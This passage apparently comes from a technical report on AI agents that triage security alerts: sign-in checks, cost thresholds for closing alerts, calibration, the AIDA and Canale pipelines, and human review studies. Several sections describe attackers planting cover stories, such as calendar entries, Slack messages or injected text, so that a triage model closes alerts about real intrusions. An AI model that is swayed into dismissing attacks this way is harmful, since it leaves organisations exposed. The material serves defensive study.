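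The same standard applies to the written verdict. The critique in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* also faults the report for statements such as "the affected product is not in use", because nothing in the report described the actual systems.

A staff record can be false from the day someone creates it. Microsoft (2026) describes how to detect fraudulent remote IT workers before and after hiring. Its example is Workday, the staff system that Elastic's triage agents consult. Outsiders can also invent staff. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, covers a criminal group that targets large companies and their IT help desks. A 2025 update reports that the group creates new identities in victims' systems and backs them with fake social media profiles.

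*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, recommends verifying a manager's approval through a contact stored in advance, never through a number or link in the request itself. It also recommends that two people approve any transaction above a set value, each verifying the request separately, because deceiving both at once takes an attacker more effort. A SOC could apply the same rule to risky changes, such as turning off logging.

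### Checking a sign-in

The device is the best place to start when checking the account that signed in from Leeds at 9:00 and Singapore at 9:40. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risky sign-ins recommends checking whether the device is registered with the company or complies with its policies. Registration is strong evidence if the laptop holds a secret key, because a thief with only the password cannot supply that key. A matching browser and operating system are much weaker evidence, because another computer can report the same details.

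The date a device was registered also matters, because attackers can register their own. A phone registered at 9:38 is no evidence that a 9:40 sign-in is legitimate. *Identity Protection Policies* (2026), a summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a response to attacker-added devices in which the system disables the device and prompts the user to sign in from a trusted one. NIST, the American standards agency, requires identity providers to record when each new authenticator (a device or secret that proves identity) is added to an account, and recommends recording where it came from. A sign-in from a laptop registered years ago could still come from a thief controlling it remotely, or from a dishonest employee.

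The next check is the strength of the authentication. A log entry showing that a sign-in satisfied multi-factor authentication (MFA) may mean that the user just touched a security key, or that the device presented a session token issued at an earlier sign-in. Anyone who steals that token can use it without completing MFA themselves. CISA recommends methods based on the FIDO/WebAuthn standards or on digital certificates, because they resist phishing and do not depend on a phone number or on someone pressing "Accept".

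Elastic uses authentication history to close some alerts without a model. One of its queries looks for a low-risk sign-on through the identity service Okta in the past 24 hours from the network address in the alert. Elastic treats a match as a sign of phishing-resistant authentication, and a single match closes the alert. But the published query does not require the sign-on to belong to the user in the alert. If an attacker shared a hotel's Wi-Fi with an Elastic employee, the employee's sign-on could close an alert about the attacker.

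Network history is easier to imitate than a device key. Elastic collects seven days of a user's sign-in locations and devices, and an address that the employee's laptop has used all week is good evidence that a login is genuine. A new address is ambiguous. The innocent travel logins in *LEGION* combine an unfamiliar place, an unknown device and a plausible foreign address, which would fit a stolen account equally well. A login that appears to come from an ordinary home connection may also be an attacker's, because some VPN services use residential addresses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises SOCs to make sure they can identify logins from these services.

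A booking helps verify stated travel if it was recorded before the alert in a system that the employee's account cannot edit. Microsoft suggests that organisations consider a "known traveler database" to compare with sign-ins. The analyst also needs the itinerary to compare with both sign-ins in the alert.

Microsoft's guide is too lenient on this point. It recommends marking the sign-in as safe once an administrator confirms that the user recently travelled to the destination, which would clear an attacker who chose to sign in from the same city. The mistake would also affect later alerts, because marking a sign-in as safe stops the system from treating similar ones as risky.

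The last check is to review what the account did next. Besides large downloads, this means looking for behaviour like Scattered Spider's. According to CISA, the group registers its own authenticators on accounts it takes over, looks for stored credentials and VPN instructions, and often searches Slack, Teams and email for signs that the victim has noticed the intrusion. A lack of suspicious activity at first is only weak evidence that the account is safe, because an attacker can wait. Elastic's pipeline finishes in under three minutes, and a system that fast has almost no later activity to examine unless it checks again after a few hours.

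### A published travel alert

Dropzone AI, which sells an AI triage agent, has published the agent's investigation of a travel alert at a financial firm. A managing director's account appeared in Monroe, Louisiana, and then in Denver less than ten minutes later. The agent concluded that the director was travelling and that the mobile network had made the location estimates unreliable. It closed the alert without a human analyst.

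| Evidence the agent used | Independent of the account? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Both Denver addresses belonged to Verizon's mobile network | Yes | A thief can use Verizon too |
| One address appeared nine times in 30 days of logs; the other was new | Yes, the user cannot edit the log | The earlier sign-ins may have been the same thief's |
| The sign-ins came from a personal iOS device that matched the user's history | Partly: the service wrote the log, but the firm did not manage the device | Another device may have reported the same details |
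| A token satisfied MFA | Yes | Someone may have stolen the token |
| The calendar listed meetings in Denver | No, unless someone else created the entries | A real trip does not show who used the session |

Dropzone AI writes that the calendar "independently verified" the director's presence in Denver. Anyone who controlled the account could probably have added the meetings to the calendar. Invitations from outside organisers would be better evidence, but Dropzone AI does not mention who created the entries or when.

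The calendar also fits poorly with the rest of the explanation. The agent discounted the Denver location because mobile IP addresses often appear in the wrong place, then used the Denver meetings to show that the location was right. If the director was in Denver, the Louisiana sign-in is the one that needs explaining, and the post does not identify the network behind it.

The authentication evidence is also confusing, because the post says each attempt failed on an expired session token but concludes that all the sign-ins passed MFA. A user whose token has expired normally has to sign in again, and passing MFA at that point would have been better evidence than anything in the table. The post doesn't mention such a sign-in or anything the account did afterwards.

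The verdict was probably still right, because a travelling executive with a phone on a mobile network is a very common cause of these alerts, and the network and sign-in records support that explanation without the calendar. But an agent that counts the calendar as independent evidence would give it the same weight if an attacker had written the entry.

### Asking the employee

Sometimes only the employee knows whether an action was theirs. Slack's *Distributed Security Alerting* describes a bot, built in the 2010s, that asked employees directly. When an employee ran a sensitive command, the bot messaged them. Once they typed an acknowledgement, it sent a second-factor prompt to their phone. An attacker who had taken over the employee's Slack account could type the acknowledgement but needed the phone to approve the prompt. If nobody answered within a few minutes, the alert went to the security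 team, so an attacker could not stop it by deleting the message. Some actions went to the team regardless of the employee's answer.

Dropbox built its own version, Securitybot, and released the code. The bot also asked for a brief explanation and required a second factor to confirm the answer. The security team received denials at once and reviewed other answers in hourly or daily batches. To avoid pestering people, the bot "snoozed" most repeat alerts, on the assumption that three administrator commands in a row, in the same context, came from the same person. An attacker who took over the session after the first confirmation could therefore repeat such commands without the bot asking about them. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the project as archived, with its last change in November 2018.

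Companies continued to use the idea after the code fell out of use. Rapid7 (2017) described a commercial product that added automatic follow-up steps to Slack's design. At GitLab (2025), the employee concerned receives the alert and states whether they recognise and authorised the activity, and the system closes or escalates the alert based on their answer. Bigham's *Distributed Alerting Slackbot with 2FA* provides a ready-made workflow that asks the employee in Slack and confirms their identity through Okta.

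Language models can now contact users to ask about an alert. Dropzone AI quotes an engineer at Pipe, a customer whose staff work remotely around the world, as saying of logins from abroad, "We just care that it's actually them." A Slack reply cannot establish that unless something outside Slack confirms who sent it. Microsoft advises contacting the user but warns that attackers may control email or Teams.

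Contacting the employee can also interrupt an attack. According to Dropzone AI, the response team at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase once messaged an employee about unusual activity. The employee then broke off contact with the attacker, and the team suspended the employee's access. In that case the message reached the real employee, who had reason to be alarmed by it.

### How far to trust the answer

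Slack and Dropbox described the benefits of their bots without publishing error rates. The closest measurement comes from a study of emails that tell people about a new login. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Lassak and colleagues, 2022), 110 people received such an email after logging in to a study website, and 119 received one about a login they had not made. Only 26 of the 119 (22%) changed their password. Another 11 (9%) said they did not act because the login was theirs.

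Among the people who really had logged in, 60 of 110 (55%) gave that explanation. "It was me" was about six times as common after a genuine login as after a false one, so it is useful evidence, but much weaker than the independent booking in the earlier odds calculation. The comparison is rough because the accounts had little value to their owners and the researchers asked people to explain their reactions, not to confirm a login. It also applies only when the question reaches the real owner, since a thief would nearly always say yes.

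There is better evidence for asking users for proof than for asking their opinion. Markert and colleagues cite a study by Doerfler and colleagues, which found that login challenges can prevent up to 94% of account hijackings that begin with phishing and all automated ones. A prompt sent after an alert may be less effective than a challenge at login, because by then the attacker is already in the account and may have added a new phone to it.

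A second factor shows only that whoever holds it approved the request. A data analyst who is copying the customer list for a competitor will confirm the download and approve the prompt on their own phone. For that alert, the SOC should ask the owner of the customer data whether anyone had requested the work, instead of asking the analyst, which would also warn them.

Honest employees may approve a prompt without thinking. CISA reports that Scattered Spider sent repeated prompts until employees pressed "Accept", a technique known as MFA fatigue. A security bot that asks about every routine command could encourage the same habit. Phishing-resistant keys prevent MFA fatigue attacks, but a busy employee may still approve the bot's request without reading it.

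### When the help desk gives away the second factor

An attacker may not need to steal an employee's phone if the help desk will transfer MFA to another device. CISA describes how Scattered Spider first calls to learn what a password reset requires, then gathers that information about a particular employee. In a later call, the group asks the help desk to reset the password or transfer MFA to a device it controls. It has also persuaded mobile carriers to move an employee's number to its own SIM card, so a text or call to the usual number may reach the attacker.

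*Attack on the helpdesk*, by New Zealand's NCSC, describes callers who claim urgency, invoke an angry boss or play the sound of a crying baby. It recommends setting clear criteria for what information staff need before they reset a password or change MFA, and instructing staff on what to do when a caller cannot meet those criteria. The UK's NCSC advises organisations to review how help desks authenticate staff before a reset, especially staff with elevated privileges.

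NIST's guidelines let an account's owner recover it with a saved recovery code, a new code sent to an address already on file, a code sent to a trusted contact, or a repeat of part of the original identity check. They also require a notice to the owner for every recovery, and identity providers must support at least two notification addresses per account. The notice gives the real employee a chance to object, unless the thief has already changed the addresses.

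All of this is recommended practice based on known attacks, but CISA and New Zealand's NCSC give no figures for how many takeovers their help-desk advice prevents. In triage, the SOC should look for a recent password reset, a new authenticator or a changed notification address before it accepts a second-factor approval for the Singapore sign-in. If the help desk moved the employee's MFA to a new phone yesterday, the prompt may go to the attacker, and someone needs to repeat the identity check.

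### The privacy cost

These checks can expose a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. To settle one false alarm, Dropzone AI's agent read the managing director's calendar for the 24 hours around the alert, including sessions at a named hotel and a private-equity summit. In Elastic's pipeline, the agent that writes the Slack summary receives an analysis with a field that can read "LEAVING SOON". If the summary included that detail, the whole security team could learn of a colleague's resignation.

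Elastic sends its data only to model providers that promise in their documentation not to retain it, which limits what outsiders keep but doesn't restrict what colleagues see. A narrower query would help with both. The travel system could return only yes or no to whether the employee had a booking, made before the alert, that put them in Singapore at 9:40, without revealing the hotel or the reason for the trip. Checking devices and sign-ins first also protects privacy, because if a company laptop and a fresh security-key sign-in already account for both locations, nobody needs to open the calendar.

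## Rules for when a model may close an alert

Even good checks leave some doubt, so a SOC has to decide how much doubt is acceptable when a model closes an alert, and how to enforce that limit when the model's judgement may be wrong.

### How low the chance of attack must be

Let p be the chance that an alert comes from an attack, R the cost of an analyst's review and M the average cost of missing an attack. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × M. Escalating it costs R, assuming that the analyst recognises any attack. Closing is cheaper only if

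p < R / M

Suppose an analyst's time costs $60 an hour and a review takes 15 minutes, so the cost of a review, R, is $15. Many missed attack alerts do no harm, because a later alert exposes the intruder. If one in 100 leads to a loss of $1 million, the average loss per missed attack alert, M, is $10,000. The model may then close an alert only if the chance of an attack is below 15 / 10,000, or 0.15%.

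The table applies this rule to the earlier example in which 1% of impossible-travel alerts came from attacks.

| Evidence | Chance of attack | If a miss costs $1,000 (limit 1.5%) | If a miss costs $10,000 (limit 0.15%) | If a miss costs $50,000 (limit 0.03%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No travel information | 1% | Close | Escalate | Escalate |
| Slack message from the account | 0.83% | Close | Escalate | Escalate |
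| Earlier booking in a separate system | 0.034% | Close | Close | Escalate |

The message never changes the decision. The booking is enough to change it if a miss costs $10,000, but if a miss costs $50,000, the SOC would also need another independent check.

Quicker reviews cost less, which lowers the limit. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) cites a median of 20–30 alerts an hour per analyst, or two to three minutes each. At that speed a review costs $2 to $3, and the booking alone would not justify closing the alert, even if a missed attack cost $10,000. The limit rises when reviews are unreliable. If analysts recognise only half of the attacks they review, each review prevents half as much harm, and the limit doubles.

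*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* uses a similar rule, escalating when p is at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). It counts the cost of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless, which makes little difference when misses cost far more than reviews. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a review, the paper's threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, compared with 10% from R / M.

The paper also adds a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts even when they fall below the 9.1% threshold. But it defines high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, and every such alert is already above the threshold, so the rule never has any effect. A useful version would cover alerts just below the threshold.

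### What Canale's training reward implied

Under the training reward that Canale used, described earlier, a model scored higher on average by closing an alert whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. Compared with the right choice, a needless review lost the model one point and a missed attack lost it 1.5 points, which put the limit at 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. To lower the limit to 0.15%, the penalty for a miss would have to be more than 660 times the penalty for a needless review.

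Canale raised the penalty for closing an attack from one point to five, which lowers the limit to about 15%. Wrongful closures of unfamiliar attack types fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of training runs but rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

The training method may explain part of this. It generates eight answers to the same alert and scores each one relative to the others. If seven answers send an attack for review and one closes it, the method rescales the gap between them, so the closing answer gets the same relative score whether the penalty is one point or five. A SOC that sets penalties for errors in a training reward can't assume the model's closures will reflect them. It needs to check those closures or enforce its limit on them in separate software.

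### Why stated confidence is a weak gate

The cost rule needs a value for p, and the model's stated confidence is the easiest one to get. On the fused alerts described earlier, Canale's confidence limit (a stated confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9) reduced the number of detected attacks that Flash-Lite lost from 17 of 39 to 11, which is still 28%, while false positives rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

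Taken literally, 90% confidence in a benign verdict leaves a 10% chance of an attack, far above the 0.15% in the example. But if that confidence is based on half of all alerts being attacks, the same evidence in a queue where only 1% are attacks would leave a chance of about 0.11%. A SOC can't tell from the confidence alone which base rate the model used, so it can't compare that confidence directly with a cost limit.

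Stated confidence is also often inaccurate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.16–0.27 when models stated their confidence in words, but only 0.03–0.11 for calibrated probabilities taken from their outputs. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found gaps of 0.46–0.48 for GPT-4o mini and about 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash when the models rated the security of code they had written. Both are older models, and rating code is a different task from triage, but the problem for a gate is the same, because insecure code with a high confidence rating would skip review.

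Training can make a model's stated confidence useless. All of Canale's fine-tuned models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every example in their training data did. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.9 to close an alert therefore never stopped them from closing one. Canale suggested calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, instead of using the confidence it states, and calibrating the result against labelled alerts, but did not test this.

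Calibration against past alerts can fail on attack types missing from those alerts. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested this on web requests rather than SOC alerts, leaving one attack type at a time out of the data used to train and calibrate a classifier and set its thresholds. One test left out path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside a website's public folders. Across ten training runs, the ModernBERT classifier rated 37% to 60% of these attacks as less than 5% likely to be attacks. Every run still escalated at least 98.4% of the familiar attacks, so testing only on familiar types would not have revealed the problem.

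A statistical guarantee did not stop a model from closing unfamiliar attacks either. Kisielewicz and colleagues used a conformal rule, which uses labelled attacks to set the closing threshold so that the system should close at most 5% of attacks on average. The guarantee holds only if new attacks resemble the labelled ones. Under this rule, ModernBERT closed 1.2% of familiar attacks, but 65% of path traversal attacks when it had not trained on them.

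Two hosted models, Jev and Clef, did much better on path traversal, closing 2% and 9% of the attacks, although their training data may have included similar ones. They closed 5% and 7% of 423 recent exploits, but 23% and 47% of the authentication bypasses among them. Many of the exploits that Jev closed looked like ordinary use of an application, as a sign-in with a stolen password can.

Some error limits are also too easy to meet. Li writes the share of all cases that a system handles automatically and gets wrong as

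R = A × Q

Here R is that share rather than the cost of a review, A is the share of cases the system acts on, and Q is its error rate on those cases. A system that never acts has an R of zero. The earlier hypothetical system that missed 20 of 50 attacks among 10,000 alerts has an R of only 0.2%, because most alerts are harmless. It would meet a 1% limit on R while missing 40% of attacks. A limit on the false-negative rate would catch this failure.

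Testing a strict limit takes a lot of data. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of the alerts a model closes are attacks, a SOC would have to recheck about 2,000 closed alerts chosen at random and find no attacks.

### Requiring more evidence before dismissal

Instead of relying on a confidence score, a SOC can require better evidence for a dismissal than for an escalation. Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) around this idea after seeing how agents failed on ALERT-BENCH. It works in rounds:

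1. An investigator agent reads the alert and requests up to five searches. Ordinary software runs them and records whether each one found records, found nothing or failed.
2. The investigator commits to a verdict, cites the records that support it and states its confidence. If it has used all five searches, it must commit with the evidence it has.
3. A challenger agent receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning. It checks whether the cited facts appear in the records, and looks for evidence against the verdict or specific information that is missing.
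4. A judge agent reads the verdict, the challenge and the evidence. It either decides or asks for another round to answer a particular question. After three rounds it must decide.

Hiding the investigator's reasoning from the challenger should make it less likely to repeat the investigator's mistakes, which was a risk when agents reviewed their own work. The judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can dismiss one only with evidence of a harmless explanation or after an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert. Under its instructions, finding no related attack activity is not enough by itself to dismiss an alert.

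This stricter standard is an instruction to a model rather than a fixed closing rule that software enforces. The software controls the order of the steps, the number of searches and the format of the answers, but the judge decides whether an investigation was thorough enough. If evidence is still missing after three rounds, the judge doesn't have to escalate.

With GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while the best of the five simpler approaches missed 40.4%. AIDA escalated 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that came from attacks, and 12 of the alerts it escalated were harmless. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3% were harmless.

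AIDA also ran more searches before dismissing an alert (4.79 on average) than before escalating one (2.27). In every attack investigation, it found at least one record before deciding. Still, four of its seven misses came from the ten attack investigations in which at least one search found nothing.

Four of AIDA's seven misses were outside website scans, the main kind of attack in the test. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 website scan alerts but only one of the other five, missing all three service scans and one of two alerts about an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate for attacks other than website scans. The two-rule script described earlier would have missed two fewer attacks than AIDA.

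AIDA costs about $0.109 and takes 12.7 seconds per alert, while the cheapest of the simpler approaches costs $0.016 per alert. If the error rates held in a queue of 10,000 alerts with 50 attacks, AIDA would cost $930 more and catch about 19 more attacks, or roughly $50 for each extra attack caught. It would also escalate about 117 harmless alerts. If a missed attack costs $10,000, the extra spending is well worth it.

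### What each part of AIDA contributes

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a smaller set of 300 alerts, with parts removed and with the model changed. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Agents used | Model | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger; the challenger decides | GPT-4.1 | 3 | 9 |
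| Investigator and judge | GPT-4.1 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 1 |
| All three | Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 |
| All three | Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 31 |
| All three | Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 |
| All three | GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 |
| All three | Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 |

Only the judge's contribution is statistically clear. When the challenger made the final decision instead, the F1 score fell from 0.952 to 0.895, mainly because needless escalations rose from one to nine. The challenger more than doubled the text the system processed, but had no clear benefit.

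The investigator alone missed no more attacks than the full system. On the larger test, the judge reversed 31 of the investigator's verdicts, and in all 31 the investigator had wrongly escalated a harmless alert. The debate between agents therefore mostly prevented false alarms. The large fall in missed attacks probably came from the investigator's instructions and the way the software recorded evidence.

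Those instructions say that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation, and that the investigator should try other searches when the first ones find little. They add that, for a scan, the text of the alert may be the only sign of an attack. This advice suits a test made up mostly of scans. A SOC could try similar instructions before paying for three agents.

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of agents. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1's totals, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of attacks. Gemma 4 missed no attacks but escalated 31 harmless alerts. A SOC that replaces the model would need to measure the system's error rates again.

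A second scenario gave similar results. AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. With only 20 attack alerts, the actual miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 25%. Both scenarios come from the same family of recorded logs.

### Deciding what the model may close in advance

Canale's complete pipeline gives the model less to decide. It has four stages:

1. Rare, severe signals, such as an attempt to break out of a software container, go straight to analysts.
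2. Fusion software combines the other signals and spreads risk between linked people, devices and services. For example, a suspicious event on a laptop also raises the risk score of its owner.
3. Any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 goes to analysts without a model seeing it.
4. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts. Its benign verdict closes an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

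Canale ran this pipeline on three simulated two-day periods, then generated three more after fixing the configuration.

| Result | First three periods | Three fresh periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Attacks detected before the model's decision | 127 | 128 |
| Detected attacks that the model lost | 0 | 4 |
| False positives per day, before and after the model | 17.8, then 5.8 | 20.0, then 5.8 |
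| Familiar attack types detected before the model's decision | 113 of 128 (88%) | 112 of 133 (84%) |
| Held-out attack types detected before the model's decision | 14 of 81 (17%) | 16 of 83 (19%) |

In the first three periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks would have reached analysts whatever the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on its verdict, and the model lost none of them. With so few attacks, its true loss rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. The model lost four attacks in the fresh periods, which confirms that it could still keep attacks from reaching analysts.

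Gemini 4 still misjudged individual alerts, closing 109 of the 395 (28%) that showed it evidence of an attack. It did not lose those attacks, because spreading risk between linked identities had produced other alerts about them. In the earlier experiment with simpler fusion, Gemini 4 closed 36% of such alerts and lost 12 of 39 detected attacks.

This also gave some protection against cover stories. A simulated attacker planted them in seven of the 25 attacks that depended on the model, over four rounds of attempts. The model closed the targeted alert in two of these attacks, but both had another alert that the attacker could not alter. Canale had planned to target an eighth attack, but the model closed that attack's only alert in a rerun with no planted text. The model had kept that alert open in the main run, so it can reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

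Canale also tested individual design choices. On one simulated period, replacing the simpler fusion with tuned rules, linked identities and the other parts of the pipeline raised the share of attacks reaching analysts from 37% to 67%, while false positives stayed at 3.3 a day. Over the first three periods, the combined limit on confidence and risk caught four attacks that Gemini 4 would otherwise have missed, but added about 2.5 false positives a day. Applying the risk limit before the model ran instead of afterwards changed no verdicts, but it cut model calls by 19% and got the most urgent alerts to analysts sooner.

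The confidence limit had no effect on the small models that always stated a confidence of 0.9. When a model trained for one pass replaced Gemini 4, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks. A model trained for two passes missed none, but left 10.2 false positives a day. A SOC therefore can't assume that the same rules will protect it equally well with a different model.

Canale tuned the detection rules on 16 attack types and then added ten others. The detection rate on these held-out types was 17% because most of them never produced an alert for the model to assess. A strict closing rule can't prevent such misses, so a SOC also needs to test its detection rules on attacks that weren't used to tune them.

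This design depends on linking identities, so the simulation's complete identity tables favour it. The simulation also contains about 46 attacks a day, so even after triage, most of the analysts' work concerned real attacks. Canale's detection pipelines found the simulated intruders only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day on real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Those logs came from a single source and had no identity tables.

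### Adding a rule about who wrote the evidence

AIDA's tests included no staff or change records. Tsegai and colleagues suggest adding tools to search account roles, asset purposes, approved maintenance and change records. These would help with alerts that logs cannot explain, but it is unknown how well AIDA would resist unverified context. Its instructions allow it to dismiss an alert when the evidence explains the activity as harmless, even if the suspected account could have written that evidence. The challenger would find the Slack message about Singapore in the records, as the investigator had cited it.

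Canale's rules do not check authorship either. An alert with a risk score below 0.9 can still close if a cover story makes the model confident enough. A SOC could add a closing rule for impossible-travel alerts, under which a benign verdict takes effect only if software confirms that:

- both sign-ins used the secret key of a company laptop registered well before the alert;
- the user completed a fresh, phishing-resistant sign-in during the suspicious session;
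- nobody had recently reset the password or added an authenticator;
- every required search finished without an error and covered the whole period.

If any condition failed, the alert would go to an analyst whatever the model's verdict. The software would not need to read the Slack message, the calendar or the model's explanation, so a more convincing story would not help a thief. Real travellers using personal phones would fail the first condition, which could create a lot of extra work. Neither Tsegai and colleagues nor Canale tested such a rule, so it is not known how many attacks it would catch or how many harmless alerts it would escalate.

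Different types of alert would also need different conditions. A dishonest data analyst would meet all four conditions, so a rule for bulk downloads would need the data owner's confirmation instead.

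## What human review catches and misses

An alert that fails a closing rule goes to an analyst, and some SOCs also have people check the alerts that the model closes. The number of false dismissals this review catches depends on which verdicts people see and how much the model's verdict influences their own.

### Who sees which verdicts

A SOC can require a person to approve every verdict before it takes effect. The reviewer then has a chance to catch any false dismissal, but must look at every alert, including thousands of harmless ones.

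If the model closes alerts itself and sends analysts only the ones it escalates, they can correct its false alarms. But they won't learn of an attack it dismissed unless the same attack raises another alert that the model escalates.

A SOC can also let the model close alerts and have someone audit a sample of the closures later. The audit catches only the false dismissals in the sample, possibly days after the attack. Its main use is to estimate how often the model closes alerts about real attacks.

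SOC staff describe several of these arrangements online. *Like a Hammer* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Arizona State University, analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Some described analysts approving or rejecting each of the model's decisions. One described a team whose models handled noisy, low-impact alerts and passed only the outliers to people. Only five described handing over whole classes of routine work with almost no human involvement. The posts can't show how common each arrangement is, because the researchers could not verify who wrote them.

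Independent human review is a useful check, but people also miss attacks when they work without a model. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for incident response agents, cites operational data suggesting that tier-2 analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks when they are short of time and information.

### Whether a wrong benign verdict sways analysts

Antipov (2026) writes in an October article, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, that analysts who were told by an AI that an alert was safe missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without AI. The figure probably comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, where the ratio was 2.7.

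For that trial, Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 security analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Each analyst judged 25 emails, and Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

- 52 worked without AI and saw the emails in random order;
- 56 saw the verdict and explanation of Microsoft's triage agent for each email, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue;
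- 59 had the queue in that same order but did not know that an agent had sorted it.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. To produce a false benign verdict, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a genuine one. Every analyst's queue contained one such email. The analysts who saw the verdicts had been told that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

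The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent. Analysts without AI never saw the agent's answer, so their column shows how often they reached it on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

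The false benign verdict raised the miss rate from 17% to 46%, or from about nine of 52 analysts to 26 of 56. With so few analysts, the true ratio between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5. Analysts who saw correct benign verdicts raised far fewer false alarms. The agent's malicious verdicts influenced analysts less in this trial, with differences between the groups small enough to be due to chance.

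The verdict may not explain the whole difference. In the group that saw verdicts, the falsely cleared email always came after the suspicious ones, among 19 harmless emails, so analysts may have stopped expecting attacks by the time they reached it. A third group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, and its error rate could help separate the two effects, but Bono reports the error rates only for the other two groups.

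Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them and can't be reassured by its verdicts. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent's benign verdicts. Closing these emails also accounts for 83% of the main productivity gain in the trial, a 6.5-fold rise in attacks found per minute of analysts' time.

However, when analysts see only escalated alerts, the agent's misses add to their own. If the agent escalates 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the SOC catches 70% of attacks. Analysts without AI caught 79%, although this difference could be due to chance. If analysts had also reviewed the benign verdicts, they would have caught 54% of the remaining 20%, or another 11% of all attacks, bringing the total to 81%.

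Bono's case against reviewing benign verdicts is too strong for an agent that makes as many mistakes as this one. In the trial queue, one in 20 benign verdicts was wrong. If analysts reviewed these verdicts at about 50 seconds an email, they would spend roughly half an hour for each extra attack they caught.

The calculation changes when false dismissals are rare. The next table applies the trial's rates to the hypothetical system that closed 9,970 alerts, 20 of them wrongly, assuming each review takes 15 minutes. Analysts may behave differently with sign-in alerts than with emails.

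| Review of the closed alerts | False dismissals caught, of 20 | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every alert without seeing the verdict | About 17 | 2,490 hours |
| Approve every verdict after seeing it | About 11 | 2,490 hours |
| Audit 500 random closures without seeing the verdict | About 1 | 125 hours |
| See escalations only | 0 | 0 hours |

Approving every verdict would take about 230 hours for each attack caught. At $60 an hour, that is nearly $14,000, more than the $10,000 average cost of a missed attack in the earlier example. A SOC in this position would do better to improve the model's rules for closing alerts, or to review only the types of alert where a missed attack would do the most harm.

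### A field study in a university SOC

The Microsoft trial measured single decisions in an artificial queue. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports what analysts did with a model's drafts in their daily work. Two doctoral students spent about 14 months as tier-1 analysts in a large university's SOC and built an agent called the Companion. It read a ticket, searched the SOC's logs, looked up the device's owner, checked outside addresses against threat databases and drafted a report. It ran on models inside the university, mostly GLM-4.7-Flash, and could not change systems or close tickets.

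Experienced analysts could use the Companion on whichever tickets they chose during the last four months. The study covers 108 tickets and six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of the tickets.

The researchers measured how similar each draft's text was to the report the analyst filed. The median score was 96.7%, but a report written from scratch would still score about 50% because both texts describe the same incident. Analysts copied 35 drafts almost word for word, used part of 63 and discarded 10. They tended either to take a draft nearly whole or to write their own.

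When analysts reused the Companion's text, they kept its verdict on 72 tickets and changed it on 36. The published counts imply that 34 of those changes made the verdict less serious and only two made it more serious.

The Companion and the analyst disagreed outright in seven cases. Each time, the Companion called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The Companion was clearly wrong in one. The alert's background notes linked to a VirusTotal page about a malware sample, and the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the user's machine. Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls. Five of these depended on how much an internet address's clean reputation should count against a rule that flagged its traffic as malicious. In four of those five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

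In these disagreements, the analysts corrected possible false alarms, not false dismissals. The Companion gave 38 benign verdicts, and the counts imply that the analysts accepted every one. All 38 may have been right, but nobody reinvestigated them independently, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have caught a wrong one.

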